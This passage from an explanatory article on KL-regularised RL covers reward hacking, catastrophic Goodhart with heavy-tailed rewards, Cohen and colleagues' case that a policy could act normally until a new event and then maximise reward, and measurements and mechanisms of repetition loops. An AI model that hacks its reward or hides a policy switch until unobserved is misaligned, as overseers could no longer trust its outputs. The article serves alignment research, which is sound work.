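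In this argument, the next such T may lie far beyond the agent's lifetime. A cruder argument avoids this problem. The current length of the history is always unprecedented, and a program can specify any length up to a trillion in about 50 bits, or 35 nats, plus a constant. So there is always a new event, and its description length grows at most roughly with the logarithm of time. The other term that depends on the history, K(v · ξ(h)), can also grow slowly, because specifying roughly how small ξ(h) is takes more bits as the history gets longer.

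Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### From Solomonoff induction to language models

In both the theorem and the repetitive loops of the previous section, most of the KL comes from switching to a simple pattern, which the reference also predicts once the policy has switched. The adaptive reference in the earlier worked example is a Bayesian predictor with a prior over how often B occurs. That prior gives no weight to the exact hypothesis "always B", so the total KL keeps growing slowly, whereas with a Solomonoff inductor it stays below a fixed cap. The theorem covers much more than repetition, since the pattern can be any behaviour that a short program generates.

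Real language models are not Solomonoff inductors. A transformer does a limited amount of computation per token, so it can't run an open-ended search through policies. Training also produces a single network, which isn't guaranteed to give every short program some probability. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a real base model gives meaningful probability to "behave normally until E, then maximise reward", which is much harder for a network to represent than continuing a loop.

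Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is unrealistic. They defend it as a formal version of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so they see its failure as a warning about models that become more careful and open-minded. They also cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Their training experiment supports their claim about switching to a simple pattern but, as they say, doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies are simple.

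In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues, one commenter compared the result to adversarial examples in image recognition, where small changes to an image fool a classifier. In both cases, an optimiser maximises a faulty function while staying close to something trusted, but closeness by one measure doesn't guarantee that the outcome looks normal. Another commenter objected that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Cohen and colleagues concede part of this objection, acknowledging that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman performance.

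*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the same property of Solomonoff induction to make an agent cautious without a KL limit. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a large negative reward, −L. When something simple and new happens, the data can't rule out hypotheses in which every reward from then on is −L. This lowers the agent's expected reward, and if that expectation falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

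If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, the reward-maximising part of the agent provably never triggers E before a mentor has. Each extra bit in the description of E therefore doubles the L required for this guarantee. The agent is not computable, and it avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. Their result depends on how fast the probability of a large error falls as the error grows. The error is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, as in a power law, and light-tailed otherwise, as in a normal distribution. The result doesn't depend on imitation, so it would apply even if the reference were the demonstrator itself.

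If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any limit ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. If utility is light-tailed and ε is near zero, that policy's average utility also stays close to the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of high proxy reward and almost unchanged utility catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

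For a numerical case, suppose true utility always lies between 0 and 1, and the error under the reference exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. The average error is then 1.5. Choose a threshold t and change the policy in one way only, by raising the chance of an error above t to 10/t. Within the groups above and below the threshold, responses keep their relative probabilities. If q is the old chance of exceeding t and p is the new one,

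KL = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a light-tailed error with an average of 1 that exceeds x with probability e^(−x).

| Threshold t | Policy's chance of exceeding t | KL in nats, power-law error | KL in nats, exponential error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
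| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the average error is between 16 and 17 in every row, while the KL falls towards zero. In the last row, the policy differs from the reference on about one response in 100,000, so average utility can't change by more than 0.00001. With the exponential error, the average error is 11 in every row, but the KL approaches 10 nats. In that case, no policy with a KL below 7.6 nats can reach an average error of 11.

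The difference comes from the term p · log(1/q), which makes up most of the KL. Each tenfold increase in t cuts p by a factor of ten. Under the exponential, log(1/q) grows tenfold and cancels this reduction, but the power law adds only 6.9 to log(1/q), which is too little to cancel it.

The result carries over to language models because next-token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over whole responses, and the per-token KLs add up to the same small total. The formula given earlier for the optimal policy does not apply when the reward is heavy-tailed, because Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, is then infinite at every β. The objective therefore has no maximum.

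Catastrophic Goodhart would occur without repetition, even with one-token responses and a reference that ignores the prefix. In a loop, the policy can hack every time at a low KL because the reference comes to assign high probability to the repeated text. In catastrophic Goodhart, the reference always assigns the hack low probability, but the policy hacks so rarely that this adds little to the average KL.

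### Conditions and objections

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without bound as β approaches zero. Independence is a strong condition, and they think real reward models violate it. In one of their counterexamples, the error is light-tailed, averages zero at every level of utility, and varies only when utility is in a middle range. Selecting for higher proxy reward then doesn't keep raising utility, because the highest scores come mostly from error.

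They use this dependence to explain why earlier experiments found that optimising a reward model too hard lowers true quality, even though reward models seem to have light tails. Reward hacking can therefore occur under a KL penalty even without heavy tails.

Heavy tails do not make catastrophic Goodhart inevitable, because the policies in the proof are only one family of high-scoring policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would raise both reward and KL, which could leave room for utility to grow. They are more pessimistic about training with a capped KL. They argue, informally and without a theorem, that once hacks score extremely high, a policy can lower the quality of its ordinary responses with little loss of reward, which leaves more of the KL budget for more extreme hacks.

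*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* is an earlier post presenting the theory. A reader objected in the comments that training would have to sample the extreme responses to learn them, and that such outliers would be easy to spot. The reply accepted the criticism and changed a claim that detection was "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining worry was about future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect.

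The table supports the objection for its most extreme row, where the reference would produce a suitable response once in 10¹⁸ attempts. In the first row the rate is one in a million, so a large training run could plausibly find such a response, but the KL is about one nat.

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but bounding can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose clipped rewards would not reflect the size of very large gains or losses.

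### Do reward models have heavy tails?

A reward model that reads a limited number of tokens has a highest possible score, so its tail can't be heavy in the mathematical sense. The practical question is whether very large scores occur often enough to behave like a heavy tail.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. On 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to what a policy would write, Starling's scores looked roughly normal.

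Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 units of average reward. The sequence has 133 tokens, so its log-probability averages about −10 per token, close to the figure for random tokens. The search optimized only for reward, so it doesn't rule out a sequence with a similar score that is much more likely under Llama, such as a repetitive one.

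These measurements suggest that the two models were light-tailed, but the sample is small, and other rewards could be heavy-tailed. The earlier post notes that financial returns are heavy-tailed and that agents exploiting bugs in physics simulators can produce values thousands of times larger than normal.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To create heavy tails for a test, they raised the absolute value of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the extremes. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO with a KL penalty.

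With the stretched rewards, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The experiment shows that heavier tails can make over-optimisation worse under a KL penalty. It does not directly demonstrate catastrophic Goodhart, because the collapse came as KL increased, whereas the theorem concerns high reward at a KL near zero. Zhang and colleagues also prove that limiting a divergence stricter than KL keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

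TOMPA, a 2026 attack, searches directly over tokens and finds nonsensical text with abnormally high reward-model scores. This makes the earlier search less reassuring, but catastrophic Goodhart also requires the score to be large compared with the text's log-improbability under the reference model.

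## Measurements of repetition in trained language models

Trained language models behave much like the adaptive reference in the worked example. Each copy of a phrase makes another copy more probable, and after enough copies a policy can keep repeating it while adding only a small fraction of a nat per token to the KL divergence. The evidence is strongest for exact repetition and much weaker for looser patterns.

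### Loops in generated text

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) drew wide attention to repetition. It compared ways of generating text from GPT-2 Large, a base model with about 760 million parameters. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and beam search, which looks for a continuation that is probable as a whole, both tended to fall into loops. For example, beam search continued a news story about unicorns by writing the name of a Mexican university over and over. Pure sampling, which draws each token in proportion to the model's probabilities, rarely looped.

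They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. A passage counted as repetitive if it ended in at least three copies of the same phrase. The last column of the table is the average −log probability under GPT-2 Large, calculated as the logarithm of the perplexity they report.

| Text | Passages ending in a loop | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 0.41 |
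| Beam search | 28.94% | 0.39 |
| Human writing | 0.28% | 2.52 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 3.12 |

GPT-2 Large gives looping text a very high probability per token, yet only 0.22% of its samples contain a loop. At that rate, a policy that loops every time needs a KL of at least 6.1 nats. The criterion for a loop is loose, since three copies of a two-word phrase are enough and human writing meets it slightly more often than the model's samples do. Loops that fill a whole passage must be rarer, so a policy that always produces them needs a larger KL.

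Holtzman and colleagues also plotted the probability of a phrase against the number of times it had already occurred. For the vast majority of phrases they tried, the probability rose with each repetition, regardless of the phrase's length and even when they picked its tokens at random. They called this a positive feedback loop. Their remedy was nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

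Whether a passage falls into a loop can depend on very few tokens. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 passages with a Llama model, found where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens there with other likely candidates, and regenerated the rest. The share of looping passages fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding. It fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling, but some of those passages might have avoided the loop on a second draw anyway. If the reference model is evenly split between a token that leads into a loop and one that doesn't, a policy that always picks the first adds only 0.7 nats of KL. The KL from entering a loop can therefore be small when the reference model is already close to entering it.

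Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, looked for the same feedback in GPT2-XL's own output. They counted four-token sequences that repeated an earlier one with a higher average probability than before. These made up 37.82% of the sequences in greedy text and 1.71% in top-p text. The measure drops when text repeats less often, so the lower top-p figure doesn't show that the feedback is weaker once a repetition has happened.

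### One sentence, a hundred times

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, made the first systematic measurement. They trained a base model with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia. They then gave it inputs that each consisted of one sentence repeated 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from novels and 1,000 made of random tokens. They supplied the repetition themselves instead of waiting for the model to loop because natural loops contain small variations and because they wanted to know whether the effect holds for any sentence.

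They tracked three measures for each copy:

- the average probability of its tokens
- the share of tokens that were more probable than in the first copy
- the share that were more probable and were also the model's top choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them

In all three collections, a single earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of over 90% of its tokens. For example, the model gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. All three measures kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues named this the self-reinforcement effect.

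The effect was stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with. The probability of sentences from Wikipedia and novels rose faster than that of random ones. Among Wikipedia sentences divided into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. A policy therefore incurs the smallest KL penalty for loops when it repeats fluent, ordinary sentences, which also incur the smallest penalty the first time it writes them.

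In Wikitext-103, a corpus of human-written text, only 0.02% of sentences exactly repeat the one before. If a reference model repeated sentences at the same rate as its training text, a policy that always repeated its last sentence would add about 8.5 nats of KL divergence with the first repeat. That is the same order of magnitude as the 6.1 nats from GPT-2 Large.

The average token probability can't be converted into KL, though, because one improbable token can dominate the total. Suppose the base model gives nine tokens of a ten-token sentence a probability of 99.9% and the other a probability of 1%. A policy certain to write that sentence incurs 4.6 nats of KL, nearly all from the one improbable token. Applying the average probability of 90% to every token would give only about 1 nat. The curves from Xu and colleagues show that the KL from continuing a repetition falls, but they can't be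 used to calculate its size.

Yan, Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), using larger base models from the OPT and LLaMA families, with 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Ten copies of the sentence raised its probability substantially in every model. In LLaMA-7B, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 3% to almost 100%, so its surprisal fell from 3.5 nats to nearly zero.

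These results differ from the earlier study's findings on nonsense. Random sentences showed a weaker effect in the 750-million-parameter model, while in these models their probability climbed to nearly one. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models and larger training sets explain the difference. At the roughly 10 nats per random token that Kwa and colleagues measured, a hack made of an eight-token nonsense phrase would add about 80 nats the first time, but a policy could then repeat it with very little extra KL.

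### Two hundred times, in recent models

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) extended the measurement to 200 copies and to eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi models. They used 150 English and 150 Chinese Wikipedia sentences, plus 22 hand-written items such as lines of dialogue, list entries and code.

The measurements are log-odds, ln( q / (1 − q) ), where q is the probability of the loop's next token. In each model, the median log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the median ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B across the eleven models.

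If the base model gives the loop's next token probability q, a policy that always writes that token has a per-token KL of −ln q at that position. Continuing the loop requires at most this much KL, because a policy that writes the token with a probability between q and 1 can have a smaller KL.

| Log-odds | Probability of the next loop token | KL per token in nats | KL for 1,000 tokens in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
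| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 105 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 18 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 99.999998% | 0.000000015 | 0.000015 |

Yu and colleagues measured a median of 0.0004 nats inside a student model's loop. If the student was certain, this corresponds to log-odds of about 7.8, which is within the range for these models.

Medians leave out the expensive tokens, and a policy that wants to continue the loop has to write those too. Chen and Wang give a formula that includes them. Let Q_n be the probability of writing one more complete copy when n copies are already there, which is the product of q over all the tokens in the copy. Starting from k copies, the probability that the loop survives for at least m more is

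P(m more copies) = Q_k · Q_{k+1} · … · Q_{k+m−1}

Under pure sampling from the reference, the negative logarithm of this product is exactly the KL for a policy that always writes those m copies. If the reference continues for another 50 copies half the time, a policy that always continues adds 0.69 nats to the KL.

After 200 copies, the median chance of leaving the loop somewhere in the next copy was about 10% in Llama-3.2-3B and about 0.016% in Qwen3-8B, the highest and lowest values among the eleven models. Each further copy therefore adds about 0.105 nats of KL with the Llama model as the reference and about 0.00016 nats with the Qwen model. If those rates stayed constant, a KL budget of 10 nats would cover about 95 more copies against Llama-3.2-3B and about 63,000 against Qwen3-8B.

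For Llama-3.2-3B, 42 tokens at the median of 0.0025 nats would add up to 0.105 nats. The median would therefore understate the KL of a 20-token sentence by about half. Other results from Chen and Wang show the same unevenness. In every model, the median token passed a probability of 95% after a single repetition. But it took between 5 and 71 repetitions, depending on the model, for even half of the sentences to have every token above 90%.

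Median log-odds can mislead, most clearly for Gemma-2-9B. It had the highest median of all the models, but with top-p sampling at 0.9, its average chance of continuing a loop from the third copy to the end of the test was 0.12%, compared with 70% for Qwen3-8B.

All eleven models were instruction-tuned, so the results are more relevant to fine-tuned reference models than to base models. The older studies cover base models, but they report average probabilities or repetition rates rather than an equivalent continuation KL. In the tests of the eleven models, the repeated text came directly after the start-of-document marker, with no user request before it. A chat prompt might change how readily a model repeats itself.

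### Pure and truncated sampling

Chen and Wang's title refers to loops that a model can't leave. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the sampler discards every alternative to the loop's next token if that token has a probability of at least 90%. If this holds at every later position, the loop never ends. Depending on the model, 71% to 100% of the test items stayed locked in this way through the last ten copies.

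Pure sampling never locks permanently into a loop, because a language model gives every token some probability. The smallest chance of escape at a single position ranged from about 2 in 10 trillion to 3 in a million across the models. If the chance of completing another copy stays at 90% or below, the loop lasts at most nine more copies on average.

A KL penalty normally uses the reference's full probabilities, so a locked loop still has a nonzero KL. The lock results do put an upper limit on each token's contribution. If a loop is locked at 0.9, no token in it adds more than 0.105 nats. A 20-token sentence therefore adds at most 2.1 nats per copy, and usually far less.

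Loops can also run for a long time without locking. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output such as tables, logs and JSON records, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. They counted how many of 360 responses looped until the limit. They also varied the temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens more likely when it is below 1.

| Sampling method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling, temperature 1 | 24 | 0 |
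| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Developers' recommended settings | 59 | 54 |

Only the first row bears on KL, because it uses the model's own probabilities. In that row, Qwen3-4B looped to the limit in 6.7% of responses. If the rate were the same for every prompt, a policy that always looped would need a KL of only 2.7 nats. Loops probably cluster on certain prompts, so the average KL would be higher and the KL on those prompts lower. Loops were less common in prose than in structured output. With the recommended settings, some kind of loop appeared in 0% of Qwen3-4B's prose responses and 21% of its structured ones, compared with 7% and 16% for Llama-3.1-8B.

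In the second row, lowering the temperature of Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of responses that looped from 0% to 11%. A lower temperature makes a model more confident without changing how it ranks possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning can also make a policy more confident than its reference, so the policy might loop more often even if looping earned no reward.

### Patterns that are not exact copies

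Much reward hacking involves no exact repetition, so it matters whether looser patterns also reinforce themselves. Yan and colleagues tested this by keeping a few tokens of a sentence fixed and replacing the rest with new random tokens in each copy. Even a single shared token became more probable as it recurred. When they kept two adjacent tokens, the probability rose from almost zero to about 40% within several copies. When other tokens separated the two, it rose to about 20%, and the size of the gap made little difference. The effect was stronger in larger models and also appeared in LLaMA-2, Mistral and GPT-J.

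This is a large change, but the continuation KL is still much higher than for exact repetition. If a policy always writes a token that the base model gives a probability of 40%, that token adds 0.9 nats. At 20%, it adds 1.6. A thousand such tokens would add 900 to 1,600 nats, compared with 2.5 for an exact loop of the same length at log-odds of 6. The KL per token is lower when more of the sentence stays fixed. With four shared tokens, the average probability reached about 80% for sentences from novels and about 50% for Wikipedia sentences, which corresponds to at least 0.2 and 0.7 nats per token.

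Yan and colleagues also tested repetition of choices rather than wording. They gave LLaMA-65B five worked examples of multiple-choice questions, then a new question. When the correct answers in the examples were spread evenly over the four letters, the model got 59.5% of the questions right when the correct answer was D and 64.4% otherwise. They then rearranged the options so that D was correct in every example. Accuracy rose to 77.2% on questions where D was correct and fell to 58.1% on the rest. The questions all differed, so the model had picked up from its prefix a tendency to answer D, though not an overwhelming one.

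Reasoning models sometimes start repeating ideas before they start repeating words. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition mathematics problems to nine open reasoning models and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperature, and they looped less as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looping in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to hard problems and 13% of responses to easy ones.

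*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of loops in reasoning models, some of numbers and some of statements, and reports that repetition of meaning comes before repetition of text. In one response, OpenThinker3-1.5B was counting ways to pair up letters. It started sensibly, then repeatedly derived the same fact about the pairs in different words, and finally repeated a single statement without end. The paper describes this sequence as typical. In another response, the model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake several times.

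Pipis and colleagues also cut off the first response just before its final loop and had QwQ-32B, the larger model that OpenThinker3 learned from, continue it. QwQ-32B did not loop and made substantial progress on the problem. By contrast, the teacher in Yu and colleagues' experiment usually continued the loop when given text that was already looping. The two results involve different models, and one rests on a single response, but together they fit the split between entry KL and continuation KL: the larger model's predictions differed from the smaller one's at the start of the loop but no longer did inside it.

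It isn't clear how much probability a reference model assigns to text in the intermediate stage, where the ideas repeat but the wording still varies. Pipis and colleagues note that next-token probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop and become more extreme as the same text recurs. This suggests that the very low continuation KL occurs mainly once the text repeats exactly.

They also reproduced the build-up in a small network trained to find paths through a graph. In one version, one in a thousand training examples only went back and forth between the same two points. This made no visible difference early in a response. But once the network had gone back and forth a few times, the probability of doing so again climbed towards one. Without those examples, it stayed roughly flat. Like the Bayesian predictor in the previous section, a network that learned this mixture perfectly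 would cap the KL of a policy that looped for a whole response, here at 6.9 nats.

Near-copies are also common in ordinary output. Chen and Wang tested samplers that penalise exact repetition and counted responses that had no exact loop but in which more than half of the lines were at least 90% similar to an earlier line. With an existing sampler, such responses made up 8.9% of structured responses from Qwen3-4B and 17.8% from Llama-3.1-8B. With a stricter version, the shares rose to 12.2% and 19.7% because a few exact loops turned into near-repeats. Some of these responses may be good, since the rows of a table often resemble each other.

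### Slow drift in topic and style

None of these experiments measures slow drift, such as a response that grows more flattering paragraph by paragraph or gradually changes the subject. Yan and colleagues say they studied only repeated surface patterns. The loops of ideas in reasoning models are closer to drift, but the text gets stuck instead of moving steadily in one direction.

The existing evidence extends most easily to drift in vocabulary. Yan and colleagues counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A good predictor should therefore give higher probability to words that have already appeared often, including words that a policy has overused.

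How much this would help a drifting policy depends on how quickly the reference adjusts. The earlier table included a policy that wrote B 56% of the time against a reference fixed at 39%, which came to 60 nats over 1,000 tokens. Suppose instead that the reference starts at 39% but updates, with a probability for B of

(39 + number of Bs so far) / (100 + number of tokens so far)

The same policy then has a total KL divergence of only about 6 nats from the reference, most of it from the first few hundred tokens. After that, the reference's predictions nearly match the policy's, and the policy could move a little further from the reference with a similarly low KL divergence.

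Whether real reference models adapt in this way to drift in tone, opinions or long-term plans has to be tested separately. One could do this by scoring the final paragraphs of drifting responses twice with the reference model, once after the drifting text and once after neutral text on the same subject. The difference between the two scores would measure how much the drifting prefix had reduced the KL for the drift.

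## Induction heads and other causes of repetition

Induction heads partly explain self-reinforcement. These components of a language model find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Switching off these heads, or certain neurons that become active during loops, usually reduces looping but doesn't eliminate it. The policy normally inherits all these components from the reference model, which is probably one reason the two make similar predictions inside a loop.

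### How a transformer copies text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the prefix and updates these vectors over a series of layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns the positions so far weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted average of the information there to the current position's vector. The rest of the layer consists of neurons, which process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the current position's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and converts the logits into probabilities.

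*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads in different layers that copies text. Given the prefix "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the circuit makes "sat" more likely to come next because "sat" followed "cat" earlier.

1. In an earlier layer, the first head adds information about the previous token to each position. The vector at "sat" now records that "cat" came just before it.
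2. In a later layer, the second head (the induction head) works at the final "cat". It puts most of its weight on positions where the recorded previous token is "cat", which here means "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" into the current vector in a form that raises the logit of "sat".

Once the model has written "sat", the same steps make "on" more likely, then "the", and so on through the sentence. The circuit doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it can also copy a string of random tokens.

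More copies strengthen the effect because attention weights sum to 1, so each added copy reduces the share that goes to unrelated tokens. In an invented example, each matching position gets 20 times the weight of a non-matching one, the repeated phrase is ten tokens long, and 100 unrelated tokens come before it. With one earlier copy, the induction head puts 16% of its attention on the matching position. With ten copies, it puts 51% on the matching positions combined, and this share approaches 69% as more copies are added.

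More copies are also better evidence about what comes next. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) describes an experiment by Edelman and colleagues on sequences of two to eight symbols, in which models had to infer from the prefix how likely each symbol was to follow another. The models first predicted all symbols equally, then by how common each was in the prefix, and finally by how often each had followed the current symbol. Induction heads that attend to every earlier continuation of the current symbol produced these final predictions, which are the best possible for this task. The adaptive reference in the earlier worked example also predicts from counts, but of single tokens instead of pairs.

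Copying also helps a model predict ordinary text, because documents repeat names, phrases and lines of code. A model that learned to predict such text well would therefore learn to copy. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one large training set, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context window.

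### Causal evidence in small and large models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and disabled individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They report strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most of this improvement in small models made only of attention layers. For small models that also have neurons, they report strong causal evidence that induction heads contribute to the improvement and moderate causal evidence that they account for most of it.

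For large models, the early evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning was mainly correlational. Induction heads form early in training, just as in-context learning improves sharply, but some other change could cause both. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova) later reported some causal evidence. Disabling a small number of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks by up to about 32%, to near random guessing.

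Şahin and colleagues instead trained two models with a billion parameters each, one normally and one without any training signal from tokens that completed a repeated pair. The second model still received those tokens as input. It developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random 25-token sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's. A stricter version, which also removed the training signal from near-matches, lowered accuracy by 89%.

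The second model could still follow looser patterns, such as naming a country's capital after seeing a few examples. It beat the normal model by a statistically significant margin on 13 of the 21 tasks where the answer wasn't in the prompt. Exact copying and this kind of generalisation therefore seem to depend on partly different components. Results about induction heads may be weak evidence about whether a reference model adapts to gradual changes in tone or argument.

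### Switching repetition on and off

These experiments tested copying and pattern recognition, which are related to looping but not the same. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) studied loops that models had produced themselves. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters and compared every neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before and after the loop began. A small number of neurons were much more active afterwards, and the activity of the top ones kept rising as the loop continued. These repetition neurons were most common in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle layers.

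Hiraoka and Inui then took 100 new looping texts per model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the start of each loop. This removed the loop in up to 25% of the texts, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than zeroing random neurons. They conclude that about 70% of looping has some other cause. They also raised the activity of the same neurons in texts that didn't loop. In one text, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then began repeating sentences from before the intervention. Raising the activity of random neurons also produced many loops, though fewer, so some looping may come simply from disturbing the model.

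Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, examined how repetition neurons relate to induction heads. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to classify a new sequence as patterned, like "U Z U Z", or random. Disabling the 31 strongest induction heads, 3% of the total, lowered the share of patterned sequences it classified correctly by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task. Disabling 250 repetition neurons in the late layers lowered it by 38 to 68 points. Disabling both groups lowered it by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks.

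Doan and colleagues infer that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which push the model to repeat. The experiment doesn't establish that order, because two partly independent routes would also explain why disabling both groups does more damage than disabling either alone. In the earlier study, the layers with the most repetition neurons didn't closely match those with the most induction heads in two of the three models compared.

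The effect on actual loops was also less specific to induction heads. Disabling the top 3% of them sharply reduced looping, but disabling random heads also reduced it somewhat. Disabling more induction heads brought some of the looping back. Disabling late-layer repetition neurons reduced looping by up to 40%. Disabling middle-layer repetition neurons also reduced it, and lowered classification performance by only 1.5 to 7 points.

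However, a LessWrong post reports that ablating induction heads increased local repetition in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The discrepancy could reflect differences between models or measures of repetition, but it makes it hard to treat induction heads as the only cause of loops.

*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest version of that single-cause account. By "toxicity" they mean that induction heads dominate the logits during repetition and leave other heads with almost no influence on the next token. Their remedy scales down the induction heads' output by a logarithmic factor. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the perplexity of generated text from 2.21 to 2.25, which they take to mean that quality barely suffered. Perplexity is a poor check here because looping text has very low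 perplexity. The paper also gives the best value of its main setting as 2 in one place and 10 in another. Wang withdrew it in December 2025, saying it needed refinement, but the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the theory.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, looked for the causes of repetition in combinations of neurons. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often interpret a feature as a topic or concept. Yao and colleagues boosted one feature at a time and called it a repetition feature if the resulting text scored at least 0.4 for repeated words. Many of the repetition features found in more than one dataset concerned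 names, times or mathematics.

The table gives average repetition scores on questions that ask for lists. The last two columns show the scores after all the repetition features in the layer were boosted or turned down.

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Other features boosted | Repetition features boosted | Repetition features turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
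| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Yao and colleagues chose the features because boosting them produced high scores, so the high scores after boosting are partly a result of that selection. Turning the features down is a more independent test, and it reduced repetition on these questions. It made almost no difference on simple factual questions, where the answers already repeated less.

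### Loops that don't start with copying

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, argue that at least two processes produce repetition, which most of these studies treat as one phenomenon. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences. With greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations fell into a loop. For each loop, they built a second prompt that contained the repeated phrase twice. The two prompts led to the same looping output, so any difference inside the model had to come from how the loop started.

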